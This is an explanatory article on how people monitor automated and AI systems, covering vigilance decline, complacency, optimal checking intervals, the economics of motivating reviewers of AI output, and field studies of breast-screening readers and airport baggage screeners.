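The computer announced 22 of the 24 events, so its reliability was about 92 percent. It missed one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone compared how well the two groups dealt with the events it missed.

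| | With the computer aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the first event | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to notice the last event | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Events noticed, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |

The two groups had practically the same number of misses. Students with the aid were significantly slower to notice its first failure but not its second; Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite. The groups also rated their own effort and attention similarly.

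The results may differ from those of the flight simulation for several reasons. Thackray and Touchstone told their students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, whereas Parasuraman's participants were told to focus on the other two tasks. The students also had no aircraft to fly. They had 90 seconds to notice each event instead of ten, so someone who checked less often could still catch it, as with Broadbent's persistent signals. With a ten-second limit, many of the events the students noticed would have counted as misses.

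### The first failure

The slow response to the first failure matters because people who supervise a very reliable machine may see it fail only once, or never. The first failure may also change how they watch the machine. Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that a single failure can considerably reduce people's trust in a system.

In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students who had the aid took about as long to notice the last failure (26 seconds) as the first (28 seconds). The gap between the groups closed mainly because students without the aid slowed from 14 seconds to 24. They had to compare altitudes unaided for two hours, and their average time for all such events rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. The aid may have spared the other group some of this vigilance decrement, or the first failure may have made that group check just carefully enough to offset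 their own tiredness. With two failures per person, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) varied the complexity of the monitoring task and had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. When people had other flight tasks to do, they were less likely to catch a late failure than an early one. Because nobody had seen an earlier failure, this experiment is closer to supervising a nearly perfect machine than the 1993 experiments were.

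But by the time of the late failure, people had been working for longer, so their attention may have declined as it does in the Clock Test. They had also watched the machine work correctly for longer, so they had more reason to rely on it. The vigilance decrement and complacency would both lead fewer people to catch a late failure, so we cannot tell which was responsible by changing only the failure's timing.

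Bailey and Scerbo studied monitoring over a longer period, testing whether people caught a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. If they rested between sessions, a vigilance decrement is a less likely explanation, because a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. But having learned that the machine rarely fails, people would still know it in the next session.

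They also found that people monitored less well when the displays took more effort to read. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment may explain why. Their students also had to report when three easy-to-see Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. They never missed these and did not become slower at finding them during the two hours, with or without the aid. Noticing two equal altitudes was harder because students had to compare numbers all over the screen. A person who still glances at a display regularly can catch an obvious failure but may miss one that requires comparing several pieces of information.

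### Machines that almost never fail

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes. It failed once to report something it should have, and it raised one false alarm.

34 percent of people noticed the automation's miss, while 67 percent noticed its false alarm. The difference was similar in the 2019 experiment, where people failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. An alarm shows the person where to look, and a quick check can show that nothing is there. When the machine misses something, there is no prompt, so the person will notice only if they look at the right feed for some other reason.

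People who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also moved their eyes in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it. This fits the idea that people catch failures when they check more actively. But the two minutes included time after the false alarm, when noticing it might have made people look around more.

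People who detected the failures rated their trust in the automation lower afterwards, and those who missed them rated it higher. Both responses are reasonable given what each person had seen, because the machine appears perfect to someone who misses every failure. But this makes a mistaken view of the machine hard to correct, since the people who check least are the least likely to discover that they should check more.

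The study shows how badly people can perform with a nearly perfect machine, but it does not show that the machine's reliability was the reason. Its summary reports no comparison group that used a less reliable version. Perhaps the missed item was hard to see, and only a third of people would have noticed it under any conditions. Because the study had 73 people and one event each, the true figure behind the 34 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 45 percent.

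### Why high reliability is hard to study

Experiments with highly reliable machines produce very little data, because the machines hardly ever fail. Parasuraman's simulation had 96 malfunctions an hour. If the computer had caught 99.9 percent of them, each participant would have had to work for more than ten hours, on average, to see one that it missed. Researchers can make the sessions longer, but then people get tired, and adding more failures means the machine is no longer highly reliable.

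Researchers usually compromise by giving each person one failure and testing more people. Each participant then provides only one yes-or-no result, which is whether they caught the failure. Suppose half the people supervising one machine catch its only failure, while 35 percent of those supervising a more reliable machine do. A researcher would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding this difference statistically significant. By comparison, Singh and colleagues tested 120 people in total, and the two experiments by Foroughi and colleagues had 96 and 73.

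Many researchers avoid the problem by studying less reliable machines. The experiments in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, for example, used automation that was 60 to 90 percent accurate to help people classify ships. Participants see many mistakes in such experiments, which makes them good for studying how people learn about a machine's mistakes, but the experiments cannot show what people do after hundreds of correct results in a row.

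Another approach is to vary people's expectations separately from the number of failures they see, since the two normally change together. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) varied how reliable people expected automation to be while they supervised it in simulated air traffic control, where it failed only once. But being told that a machine is reliable is not the same as having used it for months, and Mackworth's instruction to expect more signals did not help his participants.

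Some recent experiments on automation in air traffic control are larger. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes one with 204 students at the University of Western Australia, who could earn a bonus for good performance. Half used a lower degree of automation and half used a higher degree, in which the machine did more of the job. The experiment did not compare levels of reliability, so it cannot show whether people check more reliable machines less.

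*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines the common situation in which people have two kinds of automation at once, one that does more of the job and one that gives more limited help. The paper concludes that having both can help when the more extensive automation fails and the limited kind stays reliable, but can do harm if both fail. An operator who uses one machine to check another may therefore be no better protected against failures that affect both.

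## When is it sensible to check less, and when does safety suffer?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a machine's failure does not by itself show that the person monitoring it was complacent. Even an optimal observer, who divides their attention as well as anyone could, will miss some failures. A miss is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than that observer would have. Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling operators complacent blamed them for what might be "the fault of poor systems design", a phrase that appears in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

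Suppose an operator watches 15 gauges and needs two seconds to read each one, so a full round takes 30 seconds. If each fault shows on one gauge for only ten seconds, she will miss more than half of them even if she never stops looking. A second operator or a warning that stayed on would help, but telling her to be less complacent would not.

### How often should a monitor look?

To apply Moray and Inagaki's test, we need to know how often an optimal observer would look. In the 1960s, John Senders started from the mathematical result that reconstructing a wave from separate readings requires taking readings at least twice as often as the wave's fastest component repeats. If a pointer's movements contain frequencies of up to 0.08 cycles a second, an observer must look about every six seconds to follow it. At 0.64 cycles a second, the observer must look more than once a second.

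*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment by Senders in which five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The students looked more often at pointers that moved faster. The relationship was almost linear, with about 2.4 extra looks for each extra cycle, close to the theoretical figure of 2.

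When Senders used six dials, two of them very slow, the slope fell to 0.6. On the fitted line, people looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theory required and at the fastest about half as often. Senders suggested that participants tended to forget where the slow pointers were.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got similar results. Their eye-tracking data also showed that the chance of someone looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed, so people did not look at fixed intervals. This is sensible, since people need to recheck a pointer near its limit sooner than one far from it. No single rate of looking is therefore optimal for a given dial.

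The best schedule also depends on how serious a miss would be. In a model by Carbonell, every look at one instrument postpones a look at the others. The risk on each instrument is the chance that it has gone past its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it has. That chance grows with the time since the last look. The monitor should look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) treats the interval between looks as something to choose for the best overall payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available.

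A simple calculation shows how the interval should change as a machine improves. Suppose that a failure continues until someone looks, that every look costs k, that failures occur λ times an hour, and that an unnoticed failure costs h an hour. If the monitor looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours on average, and the total cost per hour is

k ÷ T + λ × h × T ÷ 2

The combined hourly cost of looking and of unnoticed failures is lowest when the time between looks is T = √(2k ÷ λh), where k is the cost of a look, λ is the failure rate and h is the hourly cost of an unnoticed failure. If a look costs $5, an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour and the machine fails once every 100 hours, the monitor should look every hour. If engineers improve the machine so that it fails once every 10,000 hours, the monitor should look every ten hours. The average harm from failures then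 falls from $5 an hour to 50 cents, even though each failure goes unnoticed for an average of five hours instead of half an hour, which an investigator might well call complacent.

People sometimes check more often than is optimal. In the experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, people predicted a randomly changing quantity and were penalized both for each look and for prediction errors. They tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when long intervals were the best strategy.

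In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied an optimal-sampling model to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They found that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can happen when looking takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a failure. In Parasuraman's simulation, for example, 60 evenly spaced looks in ten minutes would catch every failure. That is about nine looks per failure with the less reliable computer and 30 with the more reliable one. If missing a failure is worse than the effort of 30 looks, it is worth looking every ten seconds at either level of reliability.

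Bagheri and Jamieson compared their model with existing data and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as they came to rely on the machine. This is good evidence against growing complacency, although people can improve and still check less than they should.

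Researchers can measure complacency against a stated standard, such as a hospital's instruction that a nurse check an infusion pump every 15 minutes. A record of her checks would show a shortfall even if the pump never failed. But the standard may be wasteful, or impossible for anyone with her other duties to meet. A shortfall therefore doesn't show that the nurse is to blame, and a hospital that investigates one should examine the standard as well as the nurse.

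### When is one check worth its cost?

Many supervisors face a simpler choice than how often to look at a dial. A machine has produced an item, such as a payment or a piece of code, and the supervisor must decide whether to check it before it takes effect. On average, the check is worth making if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $5 of the supervisor's time and catches 80 percent of errors, and each uncaught error causes a loss of $1,000. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 1 in 160. The supervisor should check every item if the machine's error rate is higher than this, but below it, checking costs more than it saves.

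If an error would cause a loss of $1 million, the break-even rate drops to 1 in 160,000. A machine that is wrong once in 10,000 items is far too unreliable to leave unchecked, even though the supervisor will usually check thousands of items before finding an error. A supervisor who handles items with both small and large potential losses should check only those with large ones, and her average rate of checking would not show whether she was doing this.

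The rule leaves out some costs. If checking leads the supervisor to reject 2 percent of correct items, at a cost of $50 each, this adds about a dollar to the cost of every check, and the break-even rate in the first example rises to about 1 in 133. The chance of catching an error may also fall as errors become rarer, as it did in the search experiments. A fall from 80 to 40 percent would alone raise the break-even rate to 1 in 80. Checking can therefore become less worthwhile as errors become rarer, because there are fewer to find and the supervisor is more likely to miss each one.

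However, checking a correct item still has some value, because it helps the supervisor learn how reliable the machine is. The rule assumes that she already knows this. If she finds no errors in n independent items, and her checks would have revealed any, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To be that confident that the error rate is below the break-even point, she would need about 480 such items for $1,000 losses and about 480,000 for $1 million losses.

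People often rely on much less experience than this. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss at Bessacarr, England, where railway workers walked back from a site without having the line closed to trains. They had done the same earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be safe again, but one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about the risk of a rare and fatal event. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor.

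Even when a supervisor applies the rule correctly, more errors can get through with a more reliable machine. In the $1,000 example, a machine that is wrong once in 150 items is worth checking. It makes about 6.7 errors per 1,000 items, of which about 1.3 escape. A machine that is wrong once in 200 items is not worth checking, so all five of its errors escape. The total cost still falls from about $6,300 to $5,000, because the supervisor no longer spends $5,000 on checks. This is an improvement if $1,000 covers the whole loss, but if the loss includes injuries to people who had no say in the decision, the supervisor has saved money by moving the risk onto them.

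### When does a better machine let more errors through?

For a whole system, the number of errors that escape depends on both the machine and the person:

escaped errors = number of actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate here covers all the machine's errors, including those in actions that nobody checks. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 95 percent of them. A better machine makes ten errors in the same number of actions.

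| | Errors | Share caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Better machine, careful supervisor | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better machine, break-even | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better machine, careless supervisor | 10 | 40% | 6 |

The better machine is worse overall only if the supervisor catches fewer than half of its errors. When errors become ten times rarer, more of them escape only if the share that people miss grows more than tenfold, which is possible only if they missed less than a tenth to begin with. If the supervisor of the first machine had caught 80 percent of its 100 errors, 20 would have escaped. The better machine makes only ten errors, so it would be safer even if nobody checked it.

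Experiments on the prevalence effect have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the increase is too small to raise the total number of misses. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's tool search, the miss rates work out to 35 missed tools per 1,000 pictures when tools were common and three when they were rare. The total is more likely to rise if people stop checking some or all of the items, which participants in that experiment could not do.

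Safety is also more likely to suffer if the remaining errors are hard to catch. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, of which 90 are obvious and ten are subtle. Its supervisor catches all the obvious errors and half the subtle ones, so she catches 95 percent overall and five escape. Engineers then eliminate the 90 obvious errors. Her catch rate drops to 50 percent although she is as careful as before, and five errors still escape because she was already catching the ones the engineers eliminated. If she now becomes even slightly less careful, more errors will escape than before the improvement. We therefore can't judge either the supervisor or the machine from the catch rate alone.

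Owners may also give a better machine more to do. If the supervisor catches 70 percent of the better machine's errors, she misses three per 1,000 actions. Doubling the number of actions raises that to six, and may also leave her half as long to check each action. Whether this makes people less safe depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 1,000 actions. If someone had been doing them by hand and making more than three errors, the change is an improvement.

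The same is true if the owner trusts the machine with more important work. Five escaped errors at $1,000 each cost $5,000, while two at $10,000 each cost $20,000. An owner who only counted escaped errors would see an improvement, even though losses had quadrupled.

Some economic models predict that a more capable machine can lower productivity even when its task stays the same. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to make and makes less as the AI becomes more proficient. When the AI's help is unreliable, the lost effort outweighs the AI's contribution, so productivity falls as proficiency rises, until the worker makes no effort at all.

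*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge mathematical ability from 44 job applications. According to a summary by Ethan Mollick that Collins quotes, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The recruiters were combining advice with their own judgement rather than looking for rare errors, so either automation bias or complacency could explain the result. Still, it suggests that better AI can lead to worse decisions among professionals doing a familiar job.

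### Why paying people to check gets harder

In most companies, the reviewer decides whether to check and bears the effort of checking, but the employer bears most of the loss from errors. The employer therefore has to give the reviewer a reason to check. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed that motivating reviewers becomes more expensive as an AI becomes more accurate, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

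*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a model that includes Bastani and Cachon's results as a special case. In the model, an employer gives a worker a series of tasks and an AI that suggests an answer to each. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker can submit the AI's answer unchecked or put effort into checking it, and more effort gives a better chance of correcting an error.

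The employer cannot see the worker's effort but can learn whether the submitted answers are correct, either for all the tasks or for a sample of them. The worker knows the AI's error rate, how much checking helps and how the employer will calculate the pay, and chooses the amount of effort that best balances pay against effort. The employer cannot reduce the pay below zero.

Suppose a worker values the effort of carefully reviewing one item at $5, the review catches 80 percent of the AI's errors, and the employer pays a fixed reward for every correct item. If the AI is wrong once in 10 items, reviewing raises the worker's chance of a reward by 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points. The reward must be at least $5 ÷ 0.08, or $62.50, to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, reviewing raises the chance by only 0.8 percentage points, and the reward must be at least $625.

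An employer can afford a large reward if it is rarely due, but this one is due for nearly every item. The AI is nearly always right, and the worker gets the reward for submitting its answer. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the employer pays the same reward only when the worker corrects an error.

| AI error rate | Reward needed | Expected pay per item, reward for every correct item | Expected pay per item, reward for corrections only |
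|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $62.50 | $61.25 | $5 |
| 1 in 100 | $625 | $623.75 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,250 | $6,248.75 | $5 |

When the employer rewards corrections, the reward grows as errors become rarer, but the worker earns it less often, so the expected pay stays at $5. The expected pay does grow with the reward if the employer rewards correct items instead. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme in which pay is a linear function of the number of correct items and the worker is indifferent to risk, the employer's expected payment must be at least C ÷ p, where C depends on the amount of effort the employer wants.

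Nearly all of this payment is what economists call rent, meaning pay beyond what would compensate the worker for the effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even without the worker's effort, so an employer must pay more to make effort worthwhile.

If each error costs the employer $1,000 and the AI is wrong once in ten items, reviewing an item is worth $80 and costs the employer $61. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, reviewing an item is worth only $8. That is still more than the reviewer's $5 of effort, so both sides could gain if the employer could see the effort. Because it can't, the employer would have to pay $624 for the review, and it is sensible to go without one.

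The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in a summary of the research, lists three ways companies may respond. They can limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it completely and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third option can save money. Suppose each error costs $4,000. With an AI that is wrong once in ten items, the reviewer's pay and missed errors together cost the employer about $141 an item. With one that is wrong once in 20, they cost about $164, and skipping review would cost $200, so the employer is better off with the less reliable AI. This happens only when the improvement in reliability is moderate. An AI that is wrong once in 100 items would cost $40 an item with no review.

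Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier economic model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They found that an organisation that wants human effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability and to leave the decision to the person.

### What the rising cost depends on

Expected pay rises in this model because the employer rewards correct answers without knowing who produced them. In many workplaces, the employer provides the AI and could keep a copy of its original answer. An employer who later learns the correct answer can then see which errors the worker corrected and reward only those corrections. Expected pay then need not rise, at least for a worker who is indifferent to risk. But most people would prefer steady pay to a $6,250 reward earned once in 1,250 items, so the employer would have to pay them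 extra.

The employer could also avoid the rising cost by fining workers for errors that escape. With the same figures, a basic payment of $6.25 an item and a fine of $6.25 ÷ p for each escaped error would make review worthwhile. A worker who reviews would expect to lose $1.25 an item in fines, which leaves $5 for the effort. But with an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 items, the fine would be $6,250 on a job that pays $6.25. Few workers would accept this or could pay it, so the assumption that pay cannot be negative is realistic.

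Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated rules, including rewards for overall accuracy, random spot checks and agreement with other reviewers. They prove that if pay depends only on which answers are correct, the payment needed to maintain effort still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. But the minimum they derive for these rules grows much more slowly than under simple rewards. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1 ÷ p, so it doubles when errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With simple rewards, the same fall makes the minimum 100 times higher.

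Judging many items together can make it much cheaper to motivate a worker to review them. Suppose the employer pays a bonus only if all 1,000 items in a batch are correct, and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 items. A worker who reviews everything has an 82 percent chance of earning the bonus, compared with 37 percent for one who reviews nothing. A bonus of about $11,100 is enough to make reviewing worthwhile. Its expected cost is about $9 an item, compared with $6,249 if each item is judged separately.

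If errors then fall to 1 in 100,000, the expected cost rises to about $630 an item. It would stay near $9 if the employer increased the batch to 100,000 items, so the proof is best read as applying to a fixed number of items. But the employer would have to verify all 100,000 answers, and one oversight would cost the worker a bonus of more than $1 million.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI give wrong answers to a small share of items whose correct answers are already known, and pays a bonus when the worker corrects one. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. If 2 percent of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $312.50 is enough to make the $5 review worthwhile. The expected cost is $5 an item even if the AI itself is almost never wrong. This works only if the worker cannot tell planted errors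 from ordinary output, because otherwise they can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else.

The model also assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, but a nurse or an engineer may check carefully because an error could kill someone. Because the model leaves out professional norms, it doesn't establish the Wharton summary's claim that such norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though the claim may be true. Workers also may not know the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI leads to better results.

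The Wharton recommendations also include using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 items, each error costs $1,000, and nine of the errors fall within 100 items that the reviewer can identify in advance. With the same 80 percent catch rate, a $5 check on one of those 100 items is worth $72, while a check on one of the other 900 is worth about 89 cents. A reviewer who checks only the 100 would catch about seven of the ten errors for a tenth of the effort. The employer could also afford to pay for these checks, because the reward needed for each correct item in that group is about $69.

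## Does the decline appear among trained people at work?

Most of the evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from volunteers doing artificial tasks. They watch a display that means nothing to them, usually at a pace they cannot change, and nobody gets hurt if they miss a signal. Radiologists and airport security officers work under different conditions, so the decline may be smaller or absent in their jobs.

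### Does the laboratory create the decline?

The psychologist Peter Hancock thinks the decline comes from people's working conditions. *In search of vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls it a form of iatrogenic disease, an illness caused by medical treatment. In his view, people do not lose any capacity during a watch, but sensibly respond less to a badly designed display that they have been forced to monitor. He therefore holds designers responsible for the decline, not the people watching.

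Under this argument, workers can still show the decline, because an employer can also make someone watch a dull display for hours. In *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017), Hancock described vigilance as "alive and growing in importance" because of automation. If he is right, the decline should appear in jobs that impose laboratory conditions and shrink in jobs that give people more control.

The problem first appeared on real patrols. A 1944 report found that wartime radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 minutes when searching for aircraft, but it gave few details of its methods and did not say how many operators took part. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 radar operators. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024)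 found that only four of the 608 studies on the vigilance decrement in a medical database were real-world studies. It missed at least one airport study, but real-world studies are still scarce. Better evidence has since come from breast screening and baggage screening, where computers record the time of each decision.

### Two readers in opposite orders

In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually work through a batch in the same order. If their attention declines, both will be least attentive for the same women at the end of the batch. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the readers would detect more cancers if one of them worked in reverse order, so that each woman had at least one fresh reader.

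The trial ran for a year in each of 46 screening centres and included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly chose whether the two readers saw each batch in the same order or opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women the two readers disagreed about | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Based on earlier records, the researchers had expected to detect one extra cancer for every 2,000 women. The 95 percent confidence interval extends only to about one extra for every 2,500, so the trial was large enough to make a benefit of the expected size unlikely.

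A trial of reading order tests for a decline only indirectly, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also examined the first reader's decisions alone. Readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4 percent to 4.6 percent. Reading forty cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for most of the decline usually seen in laboratories to appear, but too short to show the effects of a long shift.

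### How can recalls fall while detection holds?

In the 2024 analysis, Taylor Phillips and colleagues used data from the same trial to follow readers for longer. They joined batches that a reader had examined with no break of 20 minutes or more between them, and measured performance over as many as 200 women. This took most readers more than two hours.

| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
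|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. The researchers also had records of cancers that appeared within three years of screening, which let them count many of the cancers that both readers had missed.

When two readers examined a batch in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women, such as the most suspicious cases coming first, cannot easily explain the fall in recalls. The fall also appeared in sessions of every length, so it did not arise because faster, stricter readers chose longer sessions. Breaks partly reversed it. Readers recalled about 5 percent of women at the start of a working day and 4.7 percent after breaks of 20 minutes or more.

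Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that, as a session went on, readers needed stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman and stopped searching sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert found the same changes when targets were rare. At the start of a session, readers recall women with only slight signs of cancer. Most of these women are healthy, so a stricter cutoff prevents many false alarms and misses few additional cancers.

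Suppose a reader examines 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, about the same proportion as in this study. The reader's d′ stays at 2.6, but her cutoff rises.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | Share of all women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 80 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 | 4.8% |
| Later, with a stricter cutoff | 74 of 100 | 248 of 9,900 | 3.2% |

False alarms fall by more than a third, while detected cancers fall by less than a tenth. The drop in detected cancers could be smaller if most cancers were either obvious or impossible to see, because changing the cutoff affects only doubtful cases.

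But if d′ stays constant and the cutoff rises, the reader must miss at least a few more cancers, and the study's estimate allows for this. For every five more women examined, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to about 8 percent fewer cancers detected, with a range from 21 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The study is good evidence against a severe decline in detection, but it does not show that detection stays the same.

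Calling the change an improvement in accuracy, as the paper does, is also too simple. In the example, the stricter cutoff spares 148 healthy women further tests but misses six more cancers. This is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The second reader may catch some of those six, so the trade-off for the whole screening programme is different from that for one reader.

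### Fewer detections in Norway

Norwegian data seem at first to contradict the English results. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. In their model, the hit rate fell from 88.6 percent for the 10th woman in a batch to 85.9 percent for the 150th. False alarms also fell, from 5.4 to 4.3 percent, as would happen if the radiologists came to require stronger evidence before flagging a possible cancer. The median reading time dropped from 35 seconds to 23, and faster reading explained an estimated 17 percent of the fall in detected cancers.

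The estimated declines in Norway and England are fairly similar. In Norway, the model's estimate of cancers detected per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 for the 10th woman to 3.6 for the 200th, a drop of 10 percent. The English estimate implies a drop of about 7 percent over the same range. Only the Norwegian result was statistically significant, but this does not mean that the true effects differ.

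The English study is better protected against bias than the one by Backmann and colleagues, who counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had reported it, and so left out any that both had missed. Staff also seem to have sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, which the radiologists then read first. Cancers were nearly twice as common among the first three women in a batch as among those after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three from their model, but if some of the flagged cases came slightly later, the early cancers may have been easier to spot than the late ones. The random reversal of batches in England provided a check on this kind of problem.

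Other studies of breast imaging have found similar changes. In an analysis of more than 120,000 three-dimensional mammograms, described in EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis*, radiologists made fewer false alarms and worked faster when they read cases one after another. In the training study *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers made fewer false alarms in larger batches but also found fewer cancers. Their overall accuracy tended to fall in batches of more than 50 scans.

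### Airport officers under pressure

European rules require airport security officers to stop examining X-rays after 20 minutes and take a break or do another job. The limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. Airports can measure detection because their software adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and shows officers whether they caught each one. The added pictures also make weapons appear more often, to counter the prevalence effect.

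The largest of these studies found a real but small decline. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed how 1,482 officers at one European airport responded to 642,035 weapon images added to X-rays of bags over two years. Officers caught fewer of the weapons as a session went on, and the decline was steeper when they examined more bags per minute. Each standard deviation of extra time in the session lowered the odds of catching a weapon by 2.6 percent. If the weapon images were spread evenly over a 20-minute session, the detection rate would drop by only about one percentage point from start to finish.

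Half-hour sessions at another airport produced a larger decline. Meuter and Lacherez reported in 2016 that when officers examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30. When they examined images more slowly, it stayed the same.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions in a smaller experiment, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They randomly divided officers at an airport into two groups. For about four months, one group could examine bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while the other kept to about 20. They analysed results from 22 officers in the first group and 19 in the second.

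The two groups caught almost the same share of added weapons, 85.5 percent in the longer sessions and 85.7 percent in the shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell with time only when officers were examining many bags per minute. Officers also became faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The experiment therefore shows that officers can work well for longer than 20 minutes if they can choose when to stop, but it does not show that they can keep watching for an hour if they have to.

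Buser and colleagues explain the pattern with the dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people avoid exhausting themselves by searching faster and reporting fewer targets. This fits the larger study, where officers became faster at passing bags when they missed a weapon, but hardly any faster at catching weapons. Neither study could measure false alarms properly, so neither can show whether officers began to require more evidence before reporting a weapon or became worse at telling weapons from harmless items. In a 2007 laboratory study, Ghylin and colleagues had professional officers work four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, which suggests that the officers began to require more evidence before reporting a target.

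The effect of a heavy workload is also uncertain, because the researchers did not control the workload. They calculated it from the number of bags an officer examined per minute, which depends partly on how fast the officer chose to work. A long queue could have made officers hurry and miss more weapons, but officers who were already losing interest could also have rushed.

### Watching a car or a nuclear plant

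Mammograms and bag X-rays normally wait for the person's decision, but many automated systems keep moving. In 2018, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and report hazards that the car might not detect. Detections fell steeply and responses slowed as the drive went on. People also found the monitoring demanding and stressful. The task was realistic, but nobody could be hurt in the simulator, so the experiment does not test the objection that people pay more attention when a miss could be dangerous.

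Laboratory experiments had suggested that automation that does more of the job helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They questioned whether the laboratory result applies to complex work.

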